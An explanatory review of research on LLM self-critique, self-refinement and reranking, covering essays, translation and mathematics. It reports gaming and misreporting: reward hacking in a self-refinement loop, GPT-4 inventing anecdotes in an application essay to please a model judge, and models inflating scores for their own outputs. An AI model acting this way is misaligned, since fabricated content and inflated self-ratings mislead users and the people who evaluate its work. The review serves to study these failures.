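# Whether self-critique and reranking improve language model outputs in substance or only on local scores

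## What self-critique and reranking do, and how a higher score can mislead

A large language model's first answer is often not the best it could give. Developers have two common ways of getting a better one without retraining the model. In self-critique, the model assesses its own output, with no outside information about whether that output is right, and then usually rewrites it. In reranking, also called best-of-N, the model produces several candidate outputs and a scorer picks one. Both methods tend to raise some score. Researchers have tested whether they also make the output better for the person who asked for it, on essays, translations, research papers, mathematics and software, and the answer varies a good deal with the task.

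### One email, two procedures

In self-refinement, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. Suppose a user asks for an email that moves Thursday's meeting with a colleague, Dana, to the following week. The model drafts: "Thursday is off. When are you free?" A program then returns the draft to the same model and asks for criticism. The model replies that the draft is curt, offers no apology and proposes no time. It then receives the request, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new version: "Hi Dana, I'm sorry, but I can't make Thursday after all. Would Tuesday at ten suit you?" The program can stop there or ask the model to criticise and rewrite the new version.

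Reranking starts from the same request but edits nothing. The program runs the request four times, choosing words with some randomness so that the emails differ, and passes all four to a judge, meaning any model or trained metric that scores or compares outputs. If the judge gives them 6, 7, 9 and 7 out of ten, the program keeps the third and discards the rest. The result can be no better than the best of the four, whereas a rewrite can contain something that no draft had, including a new mistake. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, needs no judge because the program keeps the most common answer. This works for a sum, where three runs out of four may end in 12, but not for emails, because no two will be the same.

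A judge would probably like the rewritten email too, but the model made up "Tuesday at ten" without seeing the user's calendar. If the user is on a plane then, the rewrite would do more harm than the rude first draft. The judge's mark is a local score, which is the number a procedure optimises on the output in hand, or one closely related to it. An improvement in substance is a gain on a measure the procedure did not optimise, such as human readers' preference, a correct answer, a program that runs, or success on new tasks.

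### Self-Refine

The starting point for the loop is Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. A single model wrote an answer, gave feedback on it and refined it, using a separate prompt for each step. It repeated the feedback and refinement for up to four rounds, stopping early if the feedback was that no further change was needed. Madaan and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same model's one-step output.

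That average mixes two kinds of measurement. Three of the tasks had a ready-made check: the share of mathematics word problems solved, the share of programs made faster, and the share of required concepts included in a text. The other four tasks, which were writing dialogue replies, reversing the sentiment of a review, making code more readable and inventing acronyms, had no such check. Human readers judged those outputs in blind comparisons, and GPT-4 was also used as a substitute for human judges. The largest gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons and its original replies won 25.4%. That 49-point gap measures how much more often the refined replies were preferred, not how many more answers were correct. In mathematics, the share of problems GPT-4 solved rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

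Self-critique can improve results on checks as well as preference ratings. GPT-4's coverage of the required concepts rose from 15% to 45%. A missing word is much easier to spot in a finished sentence than a faulty step in a calculation. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback identified no errors 94% of the time.

### Four ways a score and substance can part

A local score can rise without a matching gain in substance because the judge is wrong, only the surface has improved, the gain came from extra computation, or the gain is limited to that one output.

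A judge that cannot check an answer has to go by how the answer looks. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives an example, though from training rather than from revising a single answer. A small model answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It was then trained to produce answers that the judge passed. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the correct ones. Accuracy then rose by about three points without the same inflation in the judge's scores, so the problem was optimising against the judge. Self-bias, a model's tendency to score its own output higher than human readers do, adds to the problem.

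Revision can produce surface gains in an email, where a warmer tone can hide an invented appointment, but also in tests scored against correct answers. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it marks the question wrong if it finds none. A second pass gives the model another chance to state its answer in a form the program can read. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer across 29 combinations of model and task, mostly with small models. In the 12 combinations where unreadable first answers were common, changes in readability outweighed changes in content. Forcing a readable answer out of reasoning the models had already written closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the researchers' estimate of its effect on content. Part of the gap remained unexplained in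 the two cases with the largest effects, so format does not account for everything. But format could reverse the apparent effect of revision. The same models on the same tasks seemed to do worse after revision when prompts tended to cut answers short, and better once the researchers had repaired the prompts.

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls instead of one, as Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, and writing more text raises accuracy by itself. The fair comparison is therefore with a majority vote over seven separate attempts. An equal-budget comparison of this kind gives each method the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested whether revising an answer works better than simply producing another one. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions,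 four of five models showed no significant gain from revising over answering afresh, and the fifth did slightly worse. Human annotators under the same conditions raised their average accuracy from 83% to 88%. When the task was to guess the rating that went with a film review, revision made all five models less accurate and the humans more accurate, though the humans had started with larger errors, which left more room to improve. Most of the models were a year or two old by then, but two from the GPT-5 series behaved in much the same way.

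Finally, even if Dana's email really is better, the next email will still start out curt. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes revision from persistent improvement by what changes. Revision changes one answer within one task, while persistent improvement changes something that later tasks also use, which may be the model's parameters or its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed model). Saving the good email would not count by itself, but adding a standing instruction to check the calendar before proposing a time would, because the rule would affect every later email, for better or worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes the same distinction by how long a change lasts. Refined outputs disappear when the episode ends, while changes to the harness accumulate. Only a held-out test, on tasks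 that played no part in the improvement, can show whether the accumulated changes help.

### What revision fixes and what it breaks

Where every answer is either right or wrong, two numbers determine what revision does to accuracy. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right. The break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × fix rate) − (share right × break rate)

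This formula only counts answers, so it holds exactly for any set of answers graded before and after revision, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*. Suppose a model first gets 80 of 100 questions right, with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 5%. Revision fixes 4 of the 20 wrong answers and breaks 4 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy stays at 80%, even though the model was four times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one.

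With the same two rates, other starting points give quite different results:

| Right at the start | Fixed per 100 | Broken per 100 | Net change, in points | Fix rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 2 | +10 | 3.3% |
| 60% | 8 | 3 | +5 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 45% |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 | 95% |

Revision neither helps nor harms when the starting accuracy equals the fix rate divided by the sum of the fix and break rates, here 20/25, or 80%. If the rates stayed the same each round, repeated revision would move accuracy towards 80% from either side. A model that began at 40% would rise to 50%, then 57.5%, and so on, while one that began at 95% would fall. Revision helps a very accurate model only if it rarely breaks correct answers. Reitich notes that at a starting accuracy of 95%, no fix rate can make up for a break rate above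 1 in 19.

In an early, much-cited test by Jie Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. These totals don't show how many answers the model fixed or broke. Because only nine answers were wrong at first, Reitich could calculate that the model fixed between none and all nine of them, and broke between 8 and 17 correct ones.

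Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often revision fixed wrong answers and broke right ones in 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Two Llama models each fixed 35% of their wrong answers, but with different results. The smaller one, on GSM8K, broke 19.1% of its right answers and still gained 25.5 points. The larger one, on yes-or-no reading questions, broke only 5.4% and lost 1.1 points. The smaller model had started at 17.4% accuracy and the larger at about 89%, so the larger had far more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. If it had broken right answers at the smaller model's rate, it would have lost about 13 points. Part of the smaller model's gain may be format repair of the kind that *The Calibration Floor* describes, since 17.4% is a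 very low first score for grade-school problems and Zhang found that answer extraction and cut-off reasoning could alter the measured outcomes.

Neither rate is fixed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did, and proposes that stronger models make deeper errors. If so, models that start out more accurate have fewer errors to fix, and those errors are harder to fix. The wording of the request also matters. When Zhang tried five revision instructions on the reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones added more breaks than fixes. Revision often makes an answer worse because the model criticizes a fault that isn't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Mistaken criticism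 of this kind was the main cause in 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong.

Much depends on whether the model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. A second pass can work out something the question already implied, so it may improve an answer even if, as Tao and colleagues argue, a model that sees only its own earlier answer gains no new information about the correct one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included a task built to allow this, in which the model must find true-or-false settings that satisfy a logical formula. Such settings are hard to find but simple to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three quarters of its wrong answers on this task and broke none of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge,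 the same model's accuracy went from 11% to 13.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Its changes there look much more like new guesses than corrections, because out of every 100 questions it fixed 11 answers and broke 8.5, losing more than three quarters of the answers it had originally got right.

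## Essays rewritten to please a model judge

No program can check whether an essay is good, so a model that revises essays must rely on a judge's opinion. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the same model is both author and judge. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers knew it mainly from training, where an algorithm changes a model's parameters to earn more reward, but Pan and colleagues looked for it in a loop that changed only the essay. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, but the experiment's controls still help to explain why a judge's scores go wrong.

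### Five rounds on 23 essays

The originals were 23 personal essays that students wrote for college applications in 2019, when they were unlikely to have had help from a language model. One copy of the model acted as the judge. It marked each essay from 1 to 10 for style, depth, detail and conventions (grammar and punctuation), gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. Another copy, working from the same rubric, acted as the author and rewrote the essay in response. This went on for five rounds.

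Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds each copy received. The author and the judge each got either one or three, which makes four settings. Every essay went through all four, giving 92 trajectories per model, each consisting of an original and its five successive rewrites.

To find out whether the rewrites were better, Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three annotators marked each essay, using the same rubric as the model. No annotator marked two essays from the same trajectory, so they couldn't give credit just because a draft had changed.

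GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. Over later rounds, GPT-3.5's marks rose well above the annotators' and stayed high, while the human marks levelled off and then fell in the last round. Conventions was the only part of the rubric where both sets of marks kept rising. For style, depth and detail, the annotators either saw no improvement after the first rewrite or thought the essays got worse in the last few rounds, so a user would have lost nothing on those qualities by stopping after one round. GPT-4 also gave its rewrites higher marks than the annotators did, but the gap was smaller and the human marks were rising in the later rounds.

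One of the published trajectories gives an idea of what the judge was rewarding. GPT-3.5 revised an essay by a student whose choral speaking team had failed to turn up for practice. The original ended with a throwaway line about the team reaching the top three. The fourth rewrite dropped this line and closed with several sentences about an "empathetic and inclusive approach" to leadership. The judge's mark for style rose from 5 for the original to 9 for this rewrite. The marks were also noisy. The third rewrite repeated the second word for word, yet the mark for detail fell from 9 to 7.

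In the other, GPT-4 revised a short essay about happiness. The judge's feedback called for personal anecdotes, so GPT-4 invented a lonely semester at college and then a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who had "learned to dance in the rain". The judge gave the first version with both stories ten out of ten on every item. In an application essay, inventing experiences is a much worse fault than writing dully. The annotators could not catch the invention either, because each of them saw only one version. GPT-4's better results with human readers may therefore be partly due to invented details that those readers had no reason to doubt.

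### Why the judge's marks rose

To test whether GPT-3.5 simply rates its own prose too highly, Pan and colleagues had another copy of the model mark each essay separately, with the same rubric but without the dialogue. This offline judge's marks stayed close to the human marks. GPT-3.5's marks diverged from them only when the marking was part of an exchange with the author.

The four settings narrow the cause further. For GPT-3.5, the results were:

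| Earlier rounds the author saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between the judge's marks and human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not significant |

The gap seemed to depend on whether the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. A judge that saw one round overrated the essays when the author also saw one, but not when the author saw three. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not significant, even though the pair had more to read than when each saw one. So neither a longer history nor what the judge saw explains the gap by itself. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model, reading the same history, come to misread the rubric in the same way. The author then makes changes that appeal only to a reader with the same misreading, such as the judge.

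This account is plausible, but the controls don't test it directly. The experiment never paired an author from one model with a judge from another, so it can't separate the effect of sharing a history from the effect of sharing a model. With only 23 trajectories in each setting, a gap that isn't significant may still be real. Finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another doesn't show that the two settings differ, which would take a direct comparison. The 92 trajectories also aren't 92 independent tests, because each original essay appears in four of them. GPT-4's smaller gap comes from comparing two models on one kind of essay, which is not enough to establish that stronger models are less prone to the problem.

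### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, put numbers on self-bias. For each output, they took the model's own score and subtracted the true score, ideally one given by a person. Their first statistic is the average of these differences:

bias = average of (own score − true score)

A positive bias means that the model overrates itself. But an average can hide lopsided errors, so they added a second statistic, called distance skewness. If x and y each run over all the differences, then:

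skewness = 1 − (sum of |x − y|) / (sum of |x + y|)

Skewness is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other and 1 when the model misjudges every output by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose a model overrates three translations by 1 point each and underrates a fourth by 3. Its bias is 0, but its skewness is 1 − 24/36, or 0.33, because it overrates more translations than it underrates.

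Xu and colleagues ran six models through up to ten rounds of self-refinement. The main task was translating 100 test sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. They took most of the true scores from BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference version. As a check, a graduate student scored Yoruba translations by three of the models before and after the ten rounds, using 50 examples.

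| Model | Human score, before and after | Model's own score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −15.1 | −6.92, −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2, −21.9 | −2.61, −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −18.3 | −8.92, −0.72 |

By the end, all three models rated their translations as almost perfect, but the student thought they were about as bad as before. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and its skewness from 0.45 to 0.69. One rater is weak evidence, but BLEURT scores also showed no real improvement.

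In one example, the reference translation describes mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first version said the opposite, that rats "have developed diabetes". Two rewrites later, that error remained, but "At this point" had become "Presently" and "he added" had become "he elaborated". GPT-4's score for its translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

The rewriting did have some effect. The later translations scored higher on a different trained metric for fluency and ease of understanding. Human ratings of literary translations are a more direct test of this split between polish and accuracy. When GPT-3.5 had to write a text containing about 30 given words, the share of its texts that included every word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off. The model's own estimate of its coverage rose much faster than the true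 figure.

These results complicate the explanation from the essay experiment, because the model's bias also grew in the loop that Xu and colleagues used, where it was given only the latest translation or feedback and not the full history. Unlike the essay loop, theirs accepted a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If the model overrated a rewrite by chance, the loop accepted it, and the next rewrite had to beat that inflated score. This would raise the measured bias even for a judge whose errors averaged out to zero, so growing bias alone does not prove favouritism.

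Reranking selects in the same way. Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, choose the best of its own Yoruba translations. Its bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. The bias of Mixtral, a larger open-weight model, rose from 12.4 to 18.5. The effect resembles optimising too hard against a reward model, which is a scorer trained to approximate human preference.

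A test with translations by a separate system gives better evidence of favouritism. At first, GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations lower than they deserved. Xu and colleagues then asked GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the translations in their own style, without trying to improve them. The paraphrases scored worse on BLEURT, but the models rated them as improvements.

Larger model size and external feedback both reduced the bias. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the bias levelled off after the fifth round, while with the two smaller versions it kept growing. For external feedback, Xu and colleagues used a separate model that compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to correct it. With this help, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily over five rounds. GPT-4 finally wrote that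 the mice were cured, and the human score for that sentence rose from −11 to −1. The models could correct many of their errors once something else had found them. However, a user who needs a translation doesn't normally have a reference to compare it with.

### Whether current models still favour their own work

In both experiments, the stronger or larger model showed less inflation. But Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Self-preference differs slightly from the bias that Xu and colleagues measured, because a judge that scores everyone generously has a positive bias without preferring its own work.

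The 2026 studies mostly test models as judges, and none of them repeats the essay loop with human readers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on recent models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers, which were unnamed and in random order. To measure self-preference, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author put it third, the self-preference is two places. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because its answer is better.

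All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference persisted without the rubric. It did not depend on labels either, since telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened it, by about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

No physicians took part in the ranking, so the study doesn't show that the other seven judges were right. A model might rank its own answer higher because it has correct information that the others lack. It might also have learned something false about a drug, repeated it in the answer and then marked the answer as accurate, much as Pan and colleagues think happened with the essay rubric. Either way, a model's high rating of its own answer is weaker evidence than a high rating from a different model.

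The different model should probably also come from a different model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that handle images as well as text, found that every model it tested favoured its own outputs. This bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Among models built on Alibaba's Qwen, judges also favoured related models in nine of 12 pairings.

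How much harm self-preference can do depends on how good the model's work is, which the research group Epoch AI has measured against human standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two of the strongest then available, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), illustrates the gap in quality. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart with too much information to read easily, while Epoch's designer had drawn a clean and simple one. A judge that preferred the model's chart would be unlikely to suggest the right changes.

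Self-preference seems to be weaker when a model judges a specific correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and found one edit for each that the program confirmed as a fix. They then asked both the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, and a different model that was new to the task whether to accept the edit. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the fixes, and the models new to the task rejected 20.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

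This is limited evidence that models don't favor their own drafts. Guey and Bougault used four older, mid-range models, because stronger ones break few of these instructions. The newcomers also varied widely in strictness, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect of less than about 13 percentage points. In 38 of the 39 cases where an author rejected a fix, its stated reason was a fault in the edit. In the other case, it just preferred the original. One edit added a required name to a limerick and, according to its author, broke the rhyme scheme. The program checked only the listed instructions, so it would have passed the limerick whether or not it still rhymed.

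## Literary translation: which qualities revision changes

When GPT-4 revised its sentence about the diabetic mice, it changed the wording but kept the mistake. One sentence can't show whether that is typical, and style matters less in medical news than in fiction. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on fiction and scored meaning separately from fluency and style.

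Nine models, from the small Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-5.2, translated narrative texts from English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and from Japanese into Chinese. They then revised their translations up to four times under one of five types of instruction. The general instruction was to produce a better translation. The error-specific instructions were to fix only accuracy or only fluency. Under evaluate-then-refine, the model first listed the errors it could find, which is self-critique in the full sense. With the monolingual prompt, the model revised without seeing the source text. With the step-by-step prompt, it researched, drafted, refined and proofread the translation.

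Models changed much more of a translation when they revised it in small segments. Given a document of about 2,000 words to revise at once, most changed little, and GPT-4o changed about 1% of the tokens. When they revised roughly a sentence at a time, with the full source and draft still provided, they typically changed 25% to 40%. Translating the whole document first and then revising it in small segments gave the most reliable gains.

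### How professionals score a translation

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, assessors highlight each error in a translation, label its type and judge how serious it is. This takes much longer than giving a score, but it can change the result. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined Chinese-to-English news translations. Crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine. Professional translators who marked errors with the whole document in view ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation.

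Tan and colleagues give each minor error a weight of 1, each major error 3 and each critical error 5. A critical error prevents the reader from understanding the text, while a major one disrupts the reading but leaves the sense clear. Their formula is:

score = max(0, 100 − 1000 × (sum of error weights) / (length in tokens))

A chapter of 2,000 tokens with ten minor errors, five major ones and one critical one has 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 penalty points. That is 15 per 1,000 tokens, so the chapter scores 85. The same method gives separate scores for accuracy, fluency, style and terminology.

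Direct assessment is quicker because the assessor only gives the passage a mark from 0 to 100 for overall quality. It can capture an impression that a list of errors misses. But people use the scale differently, and *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) warns that this problem gets worse with longer texts.

### What the assessors found

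Tan and colleagues hired professional translation companies to apply both methods to more than a million translated words from four of the models. The assessors saw four or five versions of a passage in random order, without knowing which system had produced which. The general prompt changed the scores as follows:

| Model | Overall MQM before revision | Change in overall MQM | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Direct assessment |
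|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.1 | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.8 | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +2.0 |

Revision raised overall quality for all four models. Human readers saw more improvement than the model judge's scores showed, whereas in the essay experiment a model judge had scored improvements that human readers did not see. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Tan and colleagues used as an automatic MQM judge, rose by only 2.0 to 5.8 points for these models after four rounds. The revision process did not use these scores, so it was not optimizing the translations for them.

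Accuracy rose for GPT-OSS-120B and fell slightly for the other three models. The results have no confidence intervals, so a fall of 0.6 or 1.2 points may not reflect a real change, but accuracy shows no improvement comparable to the one in style.

Tan and colleagues conclude that fluency improved most. That fits the automatic judge's scores, but for three of the four models the human assessors found a larger gain in style and terminology than in fluency. Part of this disagreement is about labels, because the assessors' instructions counted awkward or unnatural phrasing as a fault of style and kept fluency for grammar, spelling and coherence.

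Asking the models to criticise their drafts before revising them had mixed results. Evaluate-then-refine scored 0.2 to 1.4 points higher on accuracy than the general prompt for every model, though accuracy still fell for the same three models. Its overall gains were smaller, especially for DeepSeek-V3, which gained 1.7 points instead of 7.8. The step-by-step procedure lowered all four models' overall scores by 1.5 to 7.2 points.

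DeepSeek-V3's critiques had little in common with the automatic judge's. It listed 1,921 errors in drafts where the judge found 643, and only about 9% of those it listed matched one of the judge's even in type. Tan and colleagues conclude that self-diagnosis is unreliable, which may be a little harsh. The human assessors gave DeepSeek-V3's drafts 45.6 and the judge gave them 85.7. If the two scales are comparable, the judge missed a great deal, and some of the extra errors DeepSeek-V3 listed may have been real.

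Only GPT-OSS-120B became more accurate, perhaps because it had the most room to improve. A translator often has to choose between keeping all the meaning and writing naturally. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" says that a teacher is nice and that she is female. "My teacher is nice" is good English but drops her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) use this example in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* to introduce a mathematical limit. They define A(N) as the highest accuracy that any translation system could reach with naturalness of at least N, and they prove that A(N) never rises as N rises. They argue that in nearly all practical cases, a system close to the limit must give up some accuracy to sound more natural, while one far below it can improve on both.

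The table fits this account. GPT-OSS-120B had by far the worst drafts and improved on every measure, while the other three models gained in style and lost a little accuracy. But four models are too few to confirm the account, and nobody knows how close any of them is to the limit.

### German and Spanish

Tan and colleagues also had professional translators compare DeepSeek-V3's drafts with its fourth revisions side by side, in passages of 200 to 300 words. The translators could call a tie, which they did in about a third of the comparisons on accuracy. Leaving ties aside, they preferred the revised version this often:

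| Quality | English to German | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 14 of 27 | 37 of 40 |
| Fluency | 32 of 33 | 46 of 47 |
| Style and terminology | 25 of 28 | 42 of 44 |

On accuracy, the German result is consistent with chance, while the Spanish result overwhelmingly favours revision. Tan and colleagues combine the two languages and get a highly significant 76% in favour of revision, but that figure is too high for German and too low for Spanish.

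The Spanish result counts against the claim that revision polishes a text without improving its meaning. The claim could still hold if fluent writing seems more accurate than it is. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view among researchers that human raters can hardly tell the two qualities apart. But the judges of the German translations favored the revised versions just as strongly for fluency, and they didn't rate them as more accurate. The two languages presumably had different judges, so the difference in results may have more to do with the judges than with the translations.

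Both studies may also be right. The change of −0.6 in DeepSeek-V3's accuracy is an average over seven language pairs, which could hide a gain in Spanish. Side-by-side comparison may also detect differences that error marking misses. Given two acceptable renderings of a joke, a translator can prefer the one closer to the original without finding an error in either. On this evidence, revision does not reliably improve accuracy across languages, but it may well do so in some.

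### Repair or restyling

Human editors usually correct the errors in a machine translation and leave the rest alone. Tan and colleagues argue that a model instead moves the text towards the kind of writing it would itself be most likely to produce, while the draft and the source limit how far the text moves. They call this distribution projection, where the distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to different texts.

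According to the automatic judge, revision raised DeepSeek-V3's fluency by 2.6 points when the prompt included the source and by 2.0 when the prompt was monolingual, so most of the gain didn't depend on the source. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points with the source but by 3.8 without it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) reported similar drift in *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models*. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly paraphrased translations without the source, its scores fell in nearly every round.

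#### Where the edits fall

Tan and colleagues found that models revising their translations were about as likely to change words they had been confident in as words they had been unsure of. If the models were looking for errors, they might be expected to change the less certain words more often. The study measured this with AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen changed word had lower confidence in the draft than a randomly chosen kept word. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not predict which words change. DeepSeek-V3 changed about a fifth of some 43,600 words, with an AUC of 0.503. The AUC for every language pair was within the range 0.485 to 0.518, and the other models showed the same pattern.

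This rules out one way of finding errors, but confidence is a poor guide to errors anyway. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a model's low confidence to predict which words professional translators would edit. Its average precision, a different measure from AUC, was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for random guessing. Even predicting one translator's edits from another's scored only 0.28 on average. A model that edited exactly as a person does would probably have an AUC only a little above 0.5, so 0.503 is weaker evidence against error repair than it looks.

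#### Strong and weak revisers

In another test, Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, and Qwen2.5-14B, the weaker, revise their own and each other's drafts. The automatic judge gave these overall MQM scores:

| Draft by | Revised by | Draft | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
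| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.8 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.1 |

Qwen2.5-14B, the weaker reviser, lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3's draft by almost ten points in a single round. DeepSeek-V3 raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B's draft by 18 points, and after three rounds that draft scored within 1.5 points of DeepSeek-V3's revisions of its own work. The choice of reviser therefore matters more than who wrote the draft, but the draft still matters, since Qwen2.5-14B's revisions of DeepSeek-V3's drafts remained about nine points better than its revisions of its own.

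The scores fit two explanations. Each model may pull the text towards its own way of writing, or DeepSeek-V3 may be good at correcting errors while Qwen2.5-14B introduces new ones.

DeepSeek-V3 must have corrected some errors of meaning as well as style when it revised Qwen2.5-14B's drafts. The drafts lost about 35 points in total, including 11.5 for accuracy errors. After three rounds of revision, they lost only 11.7 in total. If every accuracy error had remained, DeepSeek-V3 would have had to remove nearly every fault of fluency, style and terminology. That is hard to believe, since its revisions of its own drafts still lost about six points for such faults.

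Tan and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 revise 16 different drafts of each document. The drafts' scores converged as they rose, especially for fluency. This is consistent with a pull towards one style, but scores can also converge because the worst drafts have the most room to improve. Measuring whether the 16 texts had grown more alike would have been a more direct test, since two translations can both score 90 and have hardly a phrase in common.

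#### What the likelihoods mean

The most direct evidence for the projection account comes from the probabilities that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its translations before and after revision. If x is the source, y the translation and |y| the translation's length in tokens, the two measures are:

s(y | x) = (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

s(y) = (1/|y|) log p(y)

s(y | x) measures how likely the translation is, per token, when the model is given the source. s(y) leaves out the source, so it reflects only how typical the translation is of text in the target language, according to the model. After four rounds of segment-by-segment revision, s(y | x) fell by 0.175 and s(y) rose by 0.057. If these are natural logarithms, an average token became about 16% less likely given the source and about 6% more likely without it.

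Bayes' rule, which Lim and colleagues use to relate the two qualities, gives a way of reading the opposite signs:

log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The last term doesn't change with revision, because the source stays the same. If p(y) goes up and p(y | x) goes down, then p(x | y) must go down, so the original is harder to reconstruct from the revised translation. This holds exactly only for the whole text and a model whose probabilities are consistent with one another, but it shows why Tan and colleagues see a text become more natural without becoming more faithful.

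However, the fall in s(y | x) is weaker evidence than it seems. By default, the models in this study wrote their drafts by taking the most probable token at every step, so a draft already has close to the highest s(y | x) that DeepSeek-V3 would give any translation. Almost any change will lower it, even correcting a real mistake. The fall is also smaller when less of the text is edited. When DeepSeek-V3 revised whole documents and changed under 2% of the tokens, s(y | x) fell by only 0.001.

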